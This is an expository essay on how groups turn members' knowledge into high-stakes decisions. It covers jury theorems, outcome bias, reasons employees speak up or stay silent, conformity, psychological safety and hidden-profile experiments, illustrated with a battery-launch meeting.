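# Candour and decision quality in groups when the stakes are high

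## How a group turns what its members know into a decision

In group decision-making, several people settle on one course of action. Juries, company boards, surgical teams and the committees that approve a new drug or AI model for release all make decisions this way. Much of the case for using a group is about information. The philosopher Christian List, in *Collective Wisdom*, describes how a group can get the facts right by pooling knowledge scattered among its members. But a group can use what one member knows only if that member says it and the others believe it and act on it.

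*Candour* means telling the people making a decision what one believes or knows about it, including any doubts. *Decision quality* means how good the decision was given what the group could have known at the time. Candour probably often improves decision quality, but it doesn't always do so, because a candid engineer can be wrong, and a group can hear every relevant fact and still choose badly.

### One decision in five steps

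Imagine a company that makes home batteries. Nine people meet to decide whether to launch a new model next week. One of them, an engineer, has seen two of the forty test units run hotter than they should, and she doubts the battery is ready.

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines a high-stakes decision as one in which the possible loss is large and reversing the decision afterwards is costly. This decision meets both conditions. (A recall would mean sending electricians into thousands of homes, and it could not undo a fire that had already happened.) The research that Kunreuther and colleagues reviewed gives little support to the hope that people reason more carefully when a mistake could be catastrophic. In one study, only 22% of subjects looked for information about probabilities when they weighed up risky managerial decisions. The review is about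 individuals, and although Kunreuther and colleagues believed that most of the lessons also apply to firms and governments, that is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

What the engineer knows has to get through five steps to affect the launch:

1. She notices that something is off in the temperature log.
2. She says so to the people who are deciding.
3. They take it in, meaning that they understand her and see that it bears on the launch.
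4. Views around the table shift, or fail to, as members hear one another.
5. Some rule combines nine views into one decision. It might be a vote, or a chair who listens and then makes up her own mind.

Real meetings revisit steps and take them out of order, but distinguishing the steps is useful because a group can lose knowledge at any of them, and a remedy for one kind of loss may not help with another.

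Researchers who study workplaces use *voice* to mean raising a concern, an idea or a fact with people who could act on it, and *silence* to mean knowingly withholding it. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, applied both terms to what employees tell, or don't tell, people above them. Candour is narrower than voice because it requires a decision to be made. Silence is also narrower than not speaking. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how employees react to a leader's negative emotions, points out that someone who rarely speaks may simply have nothing to say. If the engineer never opened the log, she isn't silent in this sense, but a manager who counts comments in the meeting can't tell whether she is withholding something or has nothing to report.

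Speaking up doesn't ensure that a group will act. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, inquiries into failures of care have found staff who kept quiet about threats to patients, and also staff who spoke up but were not acted on until disaster struck. Sometimes the wording alone affects what listeners take in. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take an earthquake seriously if they hear that a plant has a 1 in 5 chance of one over its 25-year life than if they hear 1 in 100 in any given year, though the two risks are nearly the same (a 1% annual chance adds up to about 22% over 25 years).

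Members change their views mostly through *deliberation*, which is discussion in which they give reasons and may revise what they think before the group decides. At its best, deliberation gives everyone a wider range of evidence to judge by than they started with. But later speakers may follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence (an information cascade), or the wish for unanimity may keep members from assessing the options realistically, which Irving Janis named groupthink.

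Hastie (2016) orders the methods for combining members' judgements by how much information members exchange. They range from free face-to-face discussion to voting and statistical averaging, whose advocates often want members to exchange nothing beforehand so that each judgement stays independent. It isn't obvious which end of the range is better.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

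If the company launches and a battery catches fire, the nine people may still have decided well. A careful group that accepts a 2% risk for good reasons will still see a fire one time in fifty, and a reckless group that accepts a 10% risk will avoid one nine times in ten.

An observer learns little from a single success. If the observer starts out thinking the group is equally likely to be the careful one or the reckless one, a launch without a fire raises the probability of "careful" from 50% to 52%. Ten such launches in a row, each with the same risk, raise it only to about 70%. A fire is more informative and lowers it from 50% to about 17%, so a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision, though well short of proof.

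People don't discount for luck in this way. In five studies, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. Experiment 1 had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran it with 692. FORRT's replication catalogue lists the rerun as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

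Keren and de Bruin (2003) concede in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality* that it is often not obvious what a good decision is. Researchers have three ways to measure decision quality, none of them ideal.

The cleanest way to measure decision quality is to give groups a task with a known answer and count how many get it right. Luck mostly averages out over many groups, and nobody can dispute the score. But these tasks are less realistic, since nobody knows the right answer to a launch decision in advance.

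Another approach is to rate the process, such as whether the group asked for the test data or considered waiting a month. Raters can do this at the time, before luck affects the outcome, but they have to assume that they know what a good process looks like. They also need to be ignorant of the outcome, because Baron and Hershey's students misjudged the quality of someone's thinking once they knew the result. *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept* compares two measures used in health care and notes that they differ over whether to measure decision quality at the moment of decision or later, when the outcome is known.

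Outcomes are a fair test of decision quality over hundreds of similar decisions, but high-stakes decisions rarely come in such numbers, and what feedback there is can mislead. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation in which participants could pay for protection. When the protection was useless, they saw the damage continue and decided that they hadn't spent enough. When it worked, they saw little damage, decided that earthquakes weren't so dangerous, and spent too little. The battery company has the same problem, because nobody will see any fires it prevents by delaying the launch and fixing the cooling.

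### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest precise explanation of why nine people should do better than one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that one option is correct. Every member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of voting for the correct option. The members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one was right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (for odd sizes) and approaches 1.

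Let each of the nine people at the battery company be right two times in three. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine are right is

C(9, *k*) × (2/3)^*k* × (1/3)^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. Adding this up for *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 gives 16,832/19,683, or about 85.5%. Each person alone manages 66.7%. The improvement comes entirely from the fact that different people make their mistakes on different occasions, so the others can outvote them.

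Now let the other eight copy whoever speaks first. The vote comes out nine to nil, which looks very convincing, and it is right 66.7% of the time. In fact it doesn't take eight copiers to do the damage:

| Members who copy the first speaker | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% |
| 1 | 82.7% |
| 2 | 77.2% |
| 3 | 70.8% |
| 4 to 8 | 66.7% |

If four members of a group of nine copy the first speaker, that speaker controls five votes. The other four members can't change a majority decision, however independently they think.

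A secret ballot stops people from copying votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, voters usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which push them towards the same mistakes. If all nine read a test summary that leaves out the two hot units, they will tend to be wrong together. If the summary misleads them so badly that each is right only one time in three, the majority is right just 14.5% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure. A more realistic version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for shared causes of error. Larger groups still do better on average, but only up to a ceiling set by the shared facts. If those facts point the wrong way in one case out of five and the right way in the rest, no number of voters will get the majority above 80%.

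The nine may still do better to talk. Discussion makes members' views more alike, but it can also make each member more accurate. By the numbers above, if the nine talk until they all hold a single view, that view has to be right more than 85.5% of the time to beat a vote without discussion. It might well be if the engineer shows everyone the temperature log. The encyclopedia conjectures that deliberation usually does improve judgement, though it grants that deliberation sometimes spreads misleading evidence or gives a bad opinion leader an audience.

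The assumption of equal competence matters too. Suppose the engineer, who knows batteries, is right 90% of the time, while her eight colleagues manage 60%. The majority is then right about 80% of the time, and the company would do better to ask her and ignore the vote. (That advice only helps if the company knows who its best judge is.)

Finally, the members have to report what they believe. If six of the nine say nothing, and the other three are no better informed than the rest, a majority of the three is right 74.1% of the time instead of 85.5%. Members may have their own reasons to hold back. Levine (2013) classifies people's motives in groups partly by whether they aim at acquiring knowledge or at managing relations with others. Even people who want only the right answer can have a reason to misreport. A juror on a panel of nine might reason that her vote only matters if the other eight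 split four to four. In that case four competent people believe the defendant innocent, so perhaps she should vote "innocent" although she believes he is guilty. If everyone reasoned like this, they would acquit a defendant whom all of them thought guilty. According to the encyclopedia, this may be partly an artefact of assuming that voters care only about the result, not about being sincere. That seems right, but the example does show that sincerity is an extra assumption.

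So the theorem supports only the fairly modest claim that having more members helps when their errors are at least partly independent and they report what they believe.

### Demonstrable answers and matters of judgement

Voters in Condorcet's model never have to persuade each other, but in real discussions the group's decision depends heavily on whether a member who has the right answer can show that it is right.

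In the Wason card selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct cards are those showing a vowel or an odd number. Typically, only 10 to 20% of people working alone solve it. But once one person in a group sees why the odd numbers matter, she can explain it, and the others can check the explanation for themselves.

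For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) collected 500 online group discussions of this task and recorded each member's answer before and after. After the discussion, 64% of the groups did better than their members had done individually. Some of that gain may come from a second look at the cards, since each group was compared with its own first attempt. A later paper from the same project, *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), reports that among the groups where at least one member finished with the correct answer, 43.8% had started with nobody who had it. Members of those groups could not have got the answer by deferring to someone who already had it at the start.

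Whether to launch a battery, by contrast, is mostly a matter of judgement, and no argument that fits into a meeting will settle it for everyone present. Groups seem to do less well on such questions. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, reports a meta-analysis that pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, in which groups performed better on problems with a correct answer than when they were looking for a consensus judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, summarising the research in the *New York University Law Review*, writes that groups tend to perform at the level of their average member when solutions are not easily demonstrable. In the nine-person example, that level is 66.7%, the same as if everybody had copied the first speaker.

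Researchers also know less about judgement, because it is harder to score. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares AI simulations of group discussion with real discussions, and bases all its main claims on the *DeliData* groups. It also includes five classroom groups that discussed the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, but treats these as exploratory because, without a correct answer, nobody can say whether a group improved.

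Most high-stakes decisions involve both questions with demonstrable answers and questions of judgment. The engineer can demonstrate how hot the battery gets, given a test bench and a few days, but no test can establish what risk of fire is acceptable. The nine people may not even be answering the same question. Some may be judging whether the battery is safe, and others whether the company can withstand a delay.

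## Why people speak up or stay silent

An engineer who sees two test units run hot may decide not to mention it, and many employees have made that kind of choice. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and 34 (85%) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the figure may not hold for workers in general.

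### The costs and benefits of speaking up

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible result by how likely it seems. In a simple version, someone speaks up if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *K*

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, *V* is what that change is worth to the speaker, *q* is the chance that she suffers for speaking, and *K* is what she would lose.

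Suppose that stopping the launch is worth $20,000 to the engineer, and she thinks speaking up has a 10% chance of stopping it. Speaking up is then worth $2,000 to her. But she also sees a 20% chance that it will lose her a promotion worth $15,000, an expected cost of $3,000, so she stays quiet. Higher stakes don't necessarily change this. A fire would mostly hurt customers and shareholders, so the value to her of stopping the launch may be a small fraction of what the company is risking, while she alone would bear the cost of speaking up.

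The losses people fear are often informal. In the interviews, the most common worry was getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30%), followed by damage to working relationships (27.5%). Fewer people (22.5%) mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues speculate that a label could ruin someone's career without anyone deciding to punish her. Coworkers might trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She would then struggle to get the cooperation her work depends on, and her poor results would seem to confirm the label. Another 20% worried about harming somebody else. One man kept quiet to avoid making his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad.

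The formula is too tidy in at least two ways. People who are afraid recall frightening incidents more easily, so they may overestimate *q*. And some people may never do the calculation, because they already have a rule that tells them to keep quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied such rules in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. They describe them as taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate, and the interviews suggested that these beliefs hold people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. A blog summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five:

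- The boss will identify with whatever you are criticising.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for you.

The rule about data would be enough to keep the engineer quiet, since two hot units out of forty are weak evidence and she has no fix to offer. Early warnings often come with weak evidence and no solution. Milliken and colleagues also found that employees learned to keep quiet partly by watching and talking to their peers, so a new manager who has never punished anyone may still hear few concerns.

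### Fear and futility

A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave as a reason for their silence that speaking up would make no difference. This is separate from fear of punishment, so in the formula it is a low *p* rather than a high *q*.

People may stay silent because speaking up seems futile at least as often as because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes figures from the management researcher Ethan Burris. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas out of a sense of futility, while 20% said they feared personal consequences. At a large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear among reasons for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. An article reprinted in BusinessDay, which draws on 439 full-time workers from the Cornell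 survey, also reports futility as the most common reason. But the ranking depends on how researchers group the answers. When Milliken and colleagues split fear into several categories, two of those categories were more common than futility.

The distinction between fear and futility matters because reducing people's fear doesn't necessarily convince them that speaking up will work. In the example above, halving the risk to the engineer's promotion cuts her expected cost to $1,500, and she speaks. But if she thinks her chance of stopping the launch is 1%, speaking is worth only $200 to her. If making her case also takes an evening that she values at $300, she will stay quiet even if the company removes every risk of punishment.

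To reduce fear, a company can change how managers react to bad news or let people raise concerns anonymously. Training staff to speak up may also help. To counter the sense that speaking up is futile, a company can show that concerns affect decisions, for instance by telling people what happened to the last concern raised and why. An anonymous suggestion box that nobody answers might reduce fear but make speaking up seem more futile.

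*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis, found that how much people speak up was more closely related to their sense of having an impact than to their sense of safety. Withholding was related to psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for taking interpersonal risks. The correlation between speaking up and withholding was only −0.15, so differences in one account for about 2% of the differences in the other. An employee who often makes suggestions may therefore still keep a serious worry to herself.

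### When several people know

The engineer might also keep quiet because a technician has seen the same log. In that case either of them could raise the alarm, and each would prefer the other to do it.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*, which *Let George Do It* describes. Each of *n* people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at a personal cost *c*. If at least one person volunteers, everyone gets a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*; otherwise, nobody gets anything.

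In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone stays silent with the same probability *s*, and nobody can do better by changing strategy. A person who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who stays silent gets *b* unless all the others stay silent too, which happens with probability *s*^(*n* − 1). People are willing to mix between the two only if both are equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *s*^(*n* − 1))

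This simplifies to *s*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *s* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* stay silent is *s*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If speaking costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
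| 10 | 84% | 17% |

A lone witness always speaks, because she gains more than she loses and has nobody to wait for. Each added witness makes the others more likely to wait, and this outweighs the chance that the new witness will speak. As the number of witnesses grows, the chance that nobody speaks approaches *c*/*b*, the ratio of what a witness loses by speaking to what she gains if anyone speaks, which is 20% here.

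Experiments support the middle column better than the last one. When experimenters ran the game with groups of 2 to 12 people, they found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but they didn't find that larger groups more often had no volunteer.

Something similar happens at work. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The voice bystander effect* that when several employees knew about a problem, each was less willing to mention it. According to Maryland Smith Research (2019), the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The pattern held when they controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would help, so fear and futility don't fully explain it. Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is especially likely when a person's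 peers get on well with managers. That makes sense, since each employee can then assume that someone with better access has already passed the problem on.

The obvious remedy is to make one named person responsible for reporting the problem. If the company tells the engineer that reporting test temperatures is her job, she has no reason to wait for the technician to do it. This works only if one person's warning is enough, as it is in the model, but a chair who ignores the first warning may need to hear a second.

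### When each person thinks the others are confident

In the volunteer's dilemma, the witnesses know that others have seen the problem. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members doubt a plan privately but each believes that the others support it. It could arise at the launch meeting as follows:

1. Six of the nine people have private doubts about the battery.
2. The chair asks for concerns. Each doubter hesitates and looks round to see how the others react.
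3. Nobody speaks, because the others are also waiting.
4. Each doubter knows that her own silence comes from caution, but takes the silence of the others as confidence.
5. Each concludes that she is nearly alone. Speaking now looks less likely to change the decision and more likely to make her look foolish.
6. The group approves the launch, and the unanimous vote seems to confirm that nobody had any doubts.

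The mistake in step 4 can be large. Suppose the engineer initially thinks that each colleague has a 50% chance of having doubts, and that nine doubters in ten would speak up. When a colleague says nothing, her estimate of the chance that he has doubts falls from 50% to about 9%, so she expects less than one ally among eight silent colleagues. If she realised that only one doubter in ten speaks up, the same silence would lower her estimate only to about 47%, and she would expect nearly four allies. Her error comes from misjudging how willing other people are to speak.

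Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with the more ordinary case where everyone knows about a problem and keeps quiet. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about staying silent, 26 said their co-workers also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it, so they didn't think they were alone. Milliken and colleagues also cite Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, who testified that knowledge of the company's shaky finances was widespread and that it had a culture of intimidation. Telling those employees that their colleagues shared their worries would probably have achieved little. It could make a big difference in the launch meeting, though, and one way to do it would be to ask all nine to write down their views before anyone speaks.

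### Disagreeing with a unanimous group

People find it harder still to speak up when the others have openly said the opposite. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested this with a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes his design. A subject sat with six to eight other people, all actors, and said which of three lines matched a reference line. On some trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and the subject, who answered near the end, had to contradict them or go along. Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials.

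A meta-analysis of 44 strict replications of the experiment, which Franzen and Mader cite, found an average error rate of 25%. Their own replication, with five actors and 202 Swiss students in the final sample, found 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. The payment was small, so their study can't show what a large reward would do.

Franzen and Mader also asked the students about politics. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, but only 29% did when the actors said they shouldn't. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. These questions are more like a launch decision than the line task is, because the students couldn't settle them by looking.

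*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how psychologists present their findings, objects that textbooks often present Asch's conformity experiments as a story of human weakness. By its count, about 75% of subjects conformed at least once, but about 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. Some of those who conformed may have believed the answer they gave, because they decided that six people were more likely to be right than they were. That isn't a failure of candour, although the group loses an independent judgement whether people hide their beliefs or defer to the majority.

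In another version, Asch had one of the actors give the correct answers. Subjects then gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. The ally makes the subject less conspicuous and gives her a reason to trust what she sees.

There is some evidence for a similar effect in the workplace. *You Speak, I Speak* (Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 661 and 548 participants and a field study with 549. People who saw a co-worker make a constructive suggestion were more inclined to make one themselves, apparently because they became more confident that they could do it and that it would achieve something. This can be reconciled with the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's speaking lets everyone else off, if the effect of a first warning depends on how the chair responds. Nobody needs to repeat a warning the chair acts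 on, but if he hesitates, the first warning makes a second one easier to give.

### Does psychological safety improve decisions?

Much of the current advice on candour is to raise psychological safety. Amy Edmondson, the researcher most associated with the idea, came to it through an unexpected result. In a study published in 1996, she compared medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals, expecting the better teams to make fewer errors. Instead, the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report and discuss errors.

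The number of recorded errors depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they report. If one unit makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them, it has 8 on record. If another makes 20 and reports 20%, it has 4 on record, and a hospital director who compares the records will praise the unit that made more errors.

Edmondson's 1999 study tested the idea on 51 teams. According to *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness*, the study found that members learned more from their mistakes in teams they considered psychologically safe, and that teams that learned more performed better.

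Later evidence mostly points the same way, but much of it only correlates answers to questionnaires. A contented employee may rate her team as both safe and effective, and success may make a team feel safe rather than the reverse. The meta-analysis in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* combined 162 papers, but that can't remove a bias they share. Sherf and colleagues followed it with a six-month panel study that also tested for reverse causality. This is better evidence, though a third factor, such as a good manager, could still produce both the feeling of safety and the candour.

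This research is also mostly about people speaking up to their bosses. Morrison's second review of the field, which drew on 158 papers from 2014 to 2021, leaves out remarks made only to peers. But in the launch meeting, the engineer has to convince her peers as well as the chair. Even a solid link between psychological safety and speaking up wouldn't show that decisions improve, because speaking up is only the second of the five steps from knowledge to decision.

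Some studies have found limits to the benefits of psychological safety. *How Psychological Safety Affects Team Performance* (Kim, Lee and Connerton, 2020) studied 104 sales and service teams in South Korea and found no direct effect on team effectiveness. The association was entirely indirect, through learning behaviour and the team's confidence in its own abilities. It may also be hard for leaders to raise psychological safety much. In *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU*, a 2026 study of a neonatal intensive care unit, differences in how leaders ran the rounds explained about 4% of the variation in psychological safety and a similar share of the variation in how much staff said they spoke up. *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) found that very high levels were associated with worse performance on routine tasks,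 though less so where colleagues held each other accountable.

Defenders of psychological safety have a good answer to the Korean result. Their theory is that feeling safe lets people admit errors and raise problems, not that it improves performance by itself, so it predicts an effect that runs entirely through learning. As for the costs, a launch decision is not a routine task. A 2023 review published by Annual Reviews concludes that psychological safety helps organisations learn and perform in changing environments, where groups most need to hear about things that nobody planned for. Morrison's earlier review also found that psychological safety is more closely tied to raising problems, which is what matters for safety decisions, than to making suggestions.

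This defence is persuasive, but it means the benefit depends on what the group does with the concerns it hears. If the chair has already promised investors a launch date, the engineer can feel safe and still see no point in speaking.

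## Why groups miss what only one member knows

A group can miss what one member knows even if nobody is afraid to speak up or thinks it would be futile. Suppose three people at the battery company have to choose between launching now and delaying. They get on well, they all want the right answer, and between them they know eleven relevant facts, all equally important.

| | Engineer | Production manager | Service manager |
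|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to launch | Orders are strong; a rival will launch soon; the factory is ready; the battery passed certification | The same four | The same four |
| Reason to delay that all three know | The phone app has a bug | The same one | The same one |
| Reasons to delay that only one knows | Two test units ran hot; a heat sensor reads low | A supplier changed its glue; some casings don't seal | Few electricians know the model; spare parts are a month away |
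| Count before the meeting | 4 to 3 for launching | 4 to 3 for launching | 4 to 3 for launching |

Together the three members know seven reasons to delay and four to launch, but each arrives favouring the launch. If they vote straight away, they will unanimously choose to launch, though none of them has knowingly withheld anything. This is a *hidden profile*, a task in which the shared facts (those every member has before the discussion) favour a worse option, and the group can find the best one only by also pooling the unshared facts. The counts in the table come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985).

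### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, four of which were bad points. Candidate A also had eight good points and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good points and eight neutral ones.

In some groups, everyone read all of this. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Each member got a different two, so the group together still had his complete profile. One version also favoured B by giving each member all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the others might know things they didn't.

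When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with unshared facts did. Discussion mostly strengthened members' first impressions instead of correcting them. In the version tilted towards B, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Overall, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who already had the most supporters or was tied for the most. The seven groups that chose A despite the unshared facts each had at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

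### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus explained the result partly by sampling. People in a meeting mention only some of what they know, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up.

Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* members know it, the chance that none of them mentions it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it comes up is

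1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member who knows a fact independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it (*p* = 0.3), a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. The figure is 51% if two people know it and 76% if all four members of a group do. Shared facts come up more often in this model even though nobody prefers to talk about them.

In the three-person meeting, a shared fact comes up 66% of the time. On average, the group will hear 2.6 of the four reasons to launch and 2.5 of the seven reasons to delay, so the discussion will sound balanced. The group would hear more reasons to delay than to launch, on average, only if *p* were above 38%.

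Stasser and Titus also proposed that people mention facts that support the option they already favour, partly because others expect them to argue for it. All three managers favour the launch, so the engineer is more likely to mention the strong orders than the hot units.

But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because members can also use what they already know. The production manager starts with four reasons to launch and three to delay. If he remembers these and adds whatever is new to him, he needs to hear only two of his colleagues' four unshared facts to change his mind. With *p* = 0.3, he hears at least two 35% of the time and exactly one, which leaves him undecided, 41% of the time. Hearing about the strong orders again shouldn't change his count. So members who counted carefully would either keep their view or move towards delaying, whereas in the 1985 experiment discussion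 moved people further towards the worse candidate.

### Evidence from pooled studies

Later experiments have reproduced the basic failure many times. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 studies and 3,189 groups. It found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, the 72-study meta-analysis that Jarrett reported, found a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance. The correlation was 0.50 in studies that measured whether members shared facts that only they had, and 0.32 in studies that measured general openness. Teams shared more when their members were alike and when more of them could have found the right answer alone, so the teams with the most to gain from exchanging facts tended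 to exchange fewer.

Both meta-analyses suggest a serious problem, but a third, which combined 45 effects from 20 publications, seems more reassuring. Groups still discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but the gap was smaller than expected, especially when groups had few options or less than 30 minutes to talk. It also tended to be smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

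These results are compatible, because a group can discuss the facts in a fairly balanced way and still choose badly. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report an example in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Their three-person groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. By the formula above, shared facts should come up 91% of the time if unshared ones come up 55% of the time, so the gap was smaller than the simple model predicts. About two thirds of these groups chose the wrong option.

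Discussing shared facts may not do much harm in itself. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everybody knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A chair should therefore focus more on drawing out what only one member knows than on cutting repetition.

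### Facts that members hear but discount

Even when a group shares every fact, members may give too little weight to the ones they didn't already know. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this without a live discussion. Participants read partial information about job candidates, then read a record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged every fact. Most of those whose initial information had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate.

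Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's explanation is that people find a new fact more important and convincing when it supports their first preference. Researchers call this the *individual preference effect*. In the battery example, suppose the production manager hears everything his colleagues know but gives each reason to delay half the weight of a reason to launch. The seven reasons to delay then add up to 3.5, against four for launching, so he still votes to launch.

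One objection is that participants who read a record of a discussion are still influenced by a group. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) pointed out that earlier demonstrations of the effect had not removed social validation, which makes a fact seem more credible when someone else confirms it. The people around a member may also affect how she weighs new facts. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found that members in the majority showed more of this bias when evaluating unshared facts than members in the minority.

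The individual preference effect may help explain why hidden profiles are so hard to fix. In the doctoral thesis *Moving the Frame Forward*, Nicholson (2019) notes that groups have continued to do badly on these tasks despite a range of interventions, most of which addressed the group rather than the individual. A rule that everyone must report what they know would get the hot units mentioned, but it wouldn't stop the production manager from deciding that two units out of forty don't matter.

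### Facts that members forget or get wrong

In both the 1985 and the 2006 experiments, the experimenters collected the fact sheets before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested how much this reliance on memory matters. They ran a version of the 1985 task in which each fact was a good, neutral or bad rating. They paid members $1 for each of the chosen candidate's good ratings and took off 50 cents for each bad one. The payments gave members a reason to find the best candidate and set the value of each fact, so members had no reason to disagree about what a fact was worth.

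Even when paid, groups working from memory found the best candidate in only 2 of 18 attempts, which is worse than guessing. When members could take their sheets into the meeting, they succeeded in all 12 attempts. The attempts with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped, but in a second experiment groups did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones.

Forgetting explains much of this. Members remembered about 33% of what they had read, and Lightle and colleagues calculated that they would need to remember at least 58% for their group to have a better than even chance of succeeding. The researchers shortened the lists for the second experiment, and members recalled 85% of the facts correctly. If groups had pooled all these facts without bias or error, they should have succeeded about 78% of the time, but they succeeded 35% of the time.

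In a study by Lightle and colleagues, groups missed the best candidate mainly because members misremembered 13% of the facts. Other members corrected 124 of the 141 mistakes about shared facts, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had seen. In a hidden profile, the unshared facts are the ones that favour the best option, so these uncorrected mistakes mostly hurt the best candidate. The researchers estimated that groups would have chosen the best candidate about 67% of the time if they had corrected both kinds of mistake equally often.

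This makes the time groups spend on shared facts look more sensible, since some of it goes into checking them. It also suggests having a second person read the temperature log. If *p* is 0.3, that raises the chance that somebody mentions the hot units from 30% to 51%, and the second reader can correct the engineer if she misremembers the temperature. (By the logic of the volunteer's dilemma, though, each of them may leave it to the other.)

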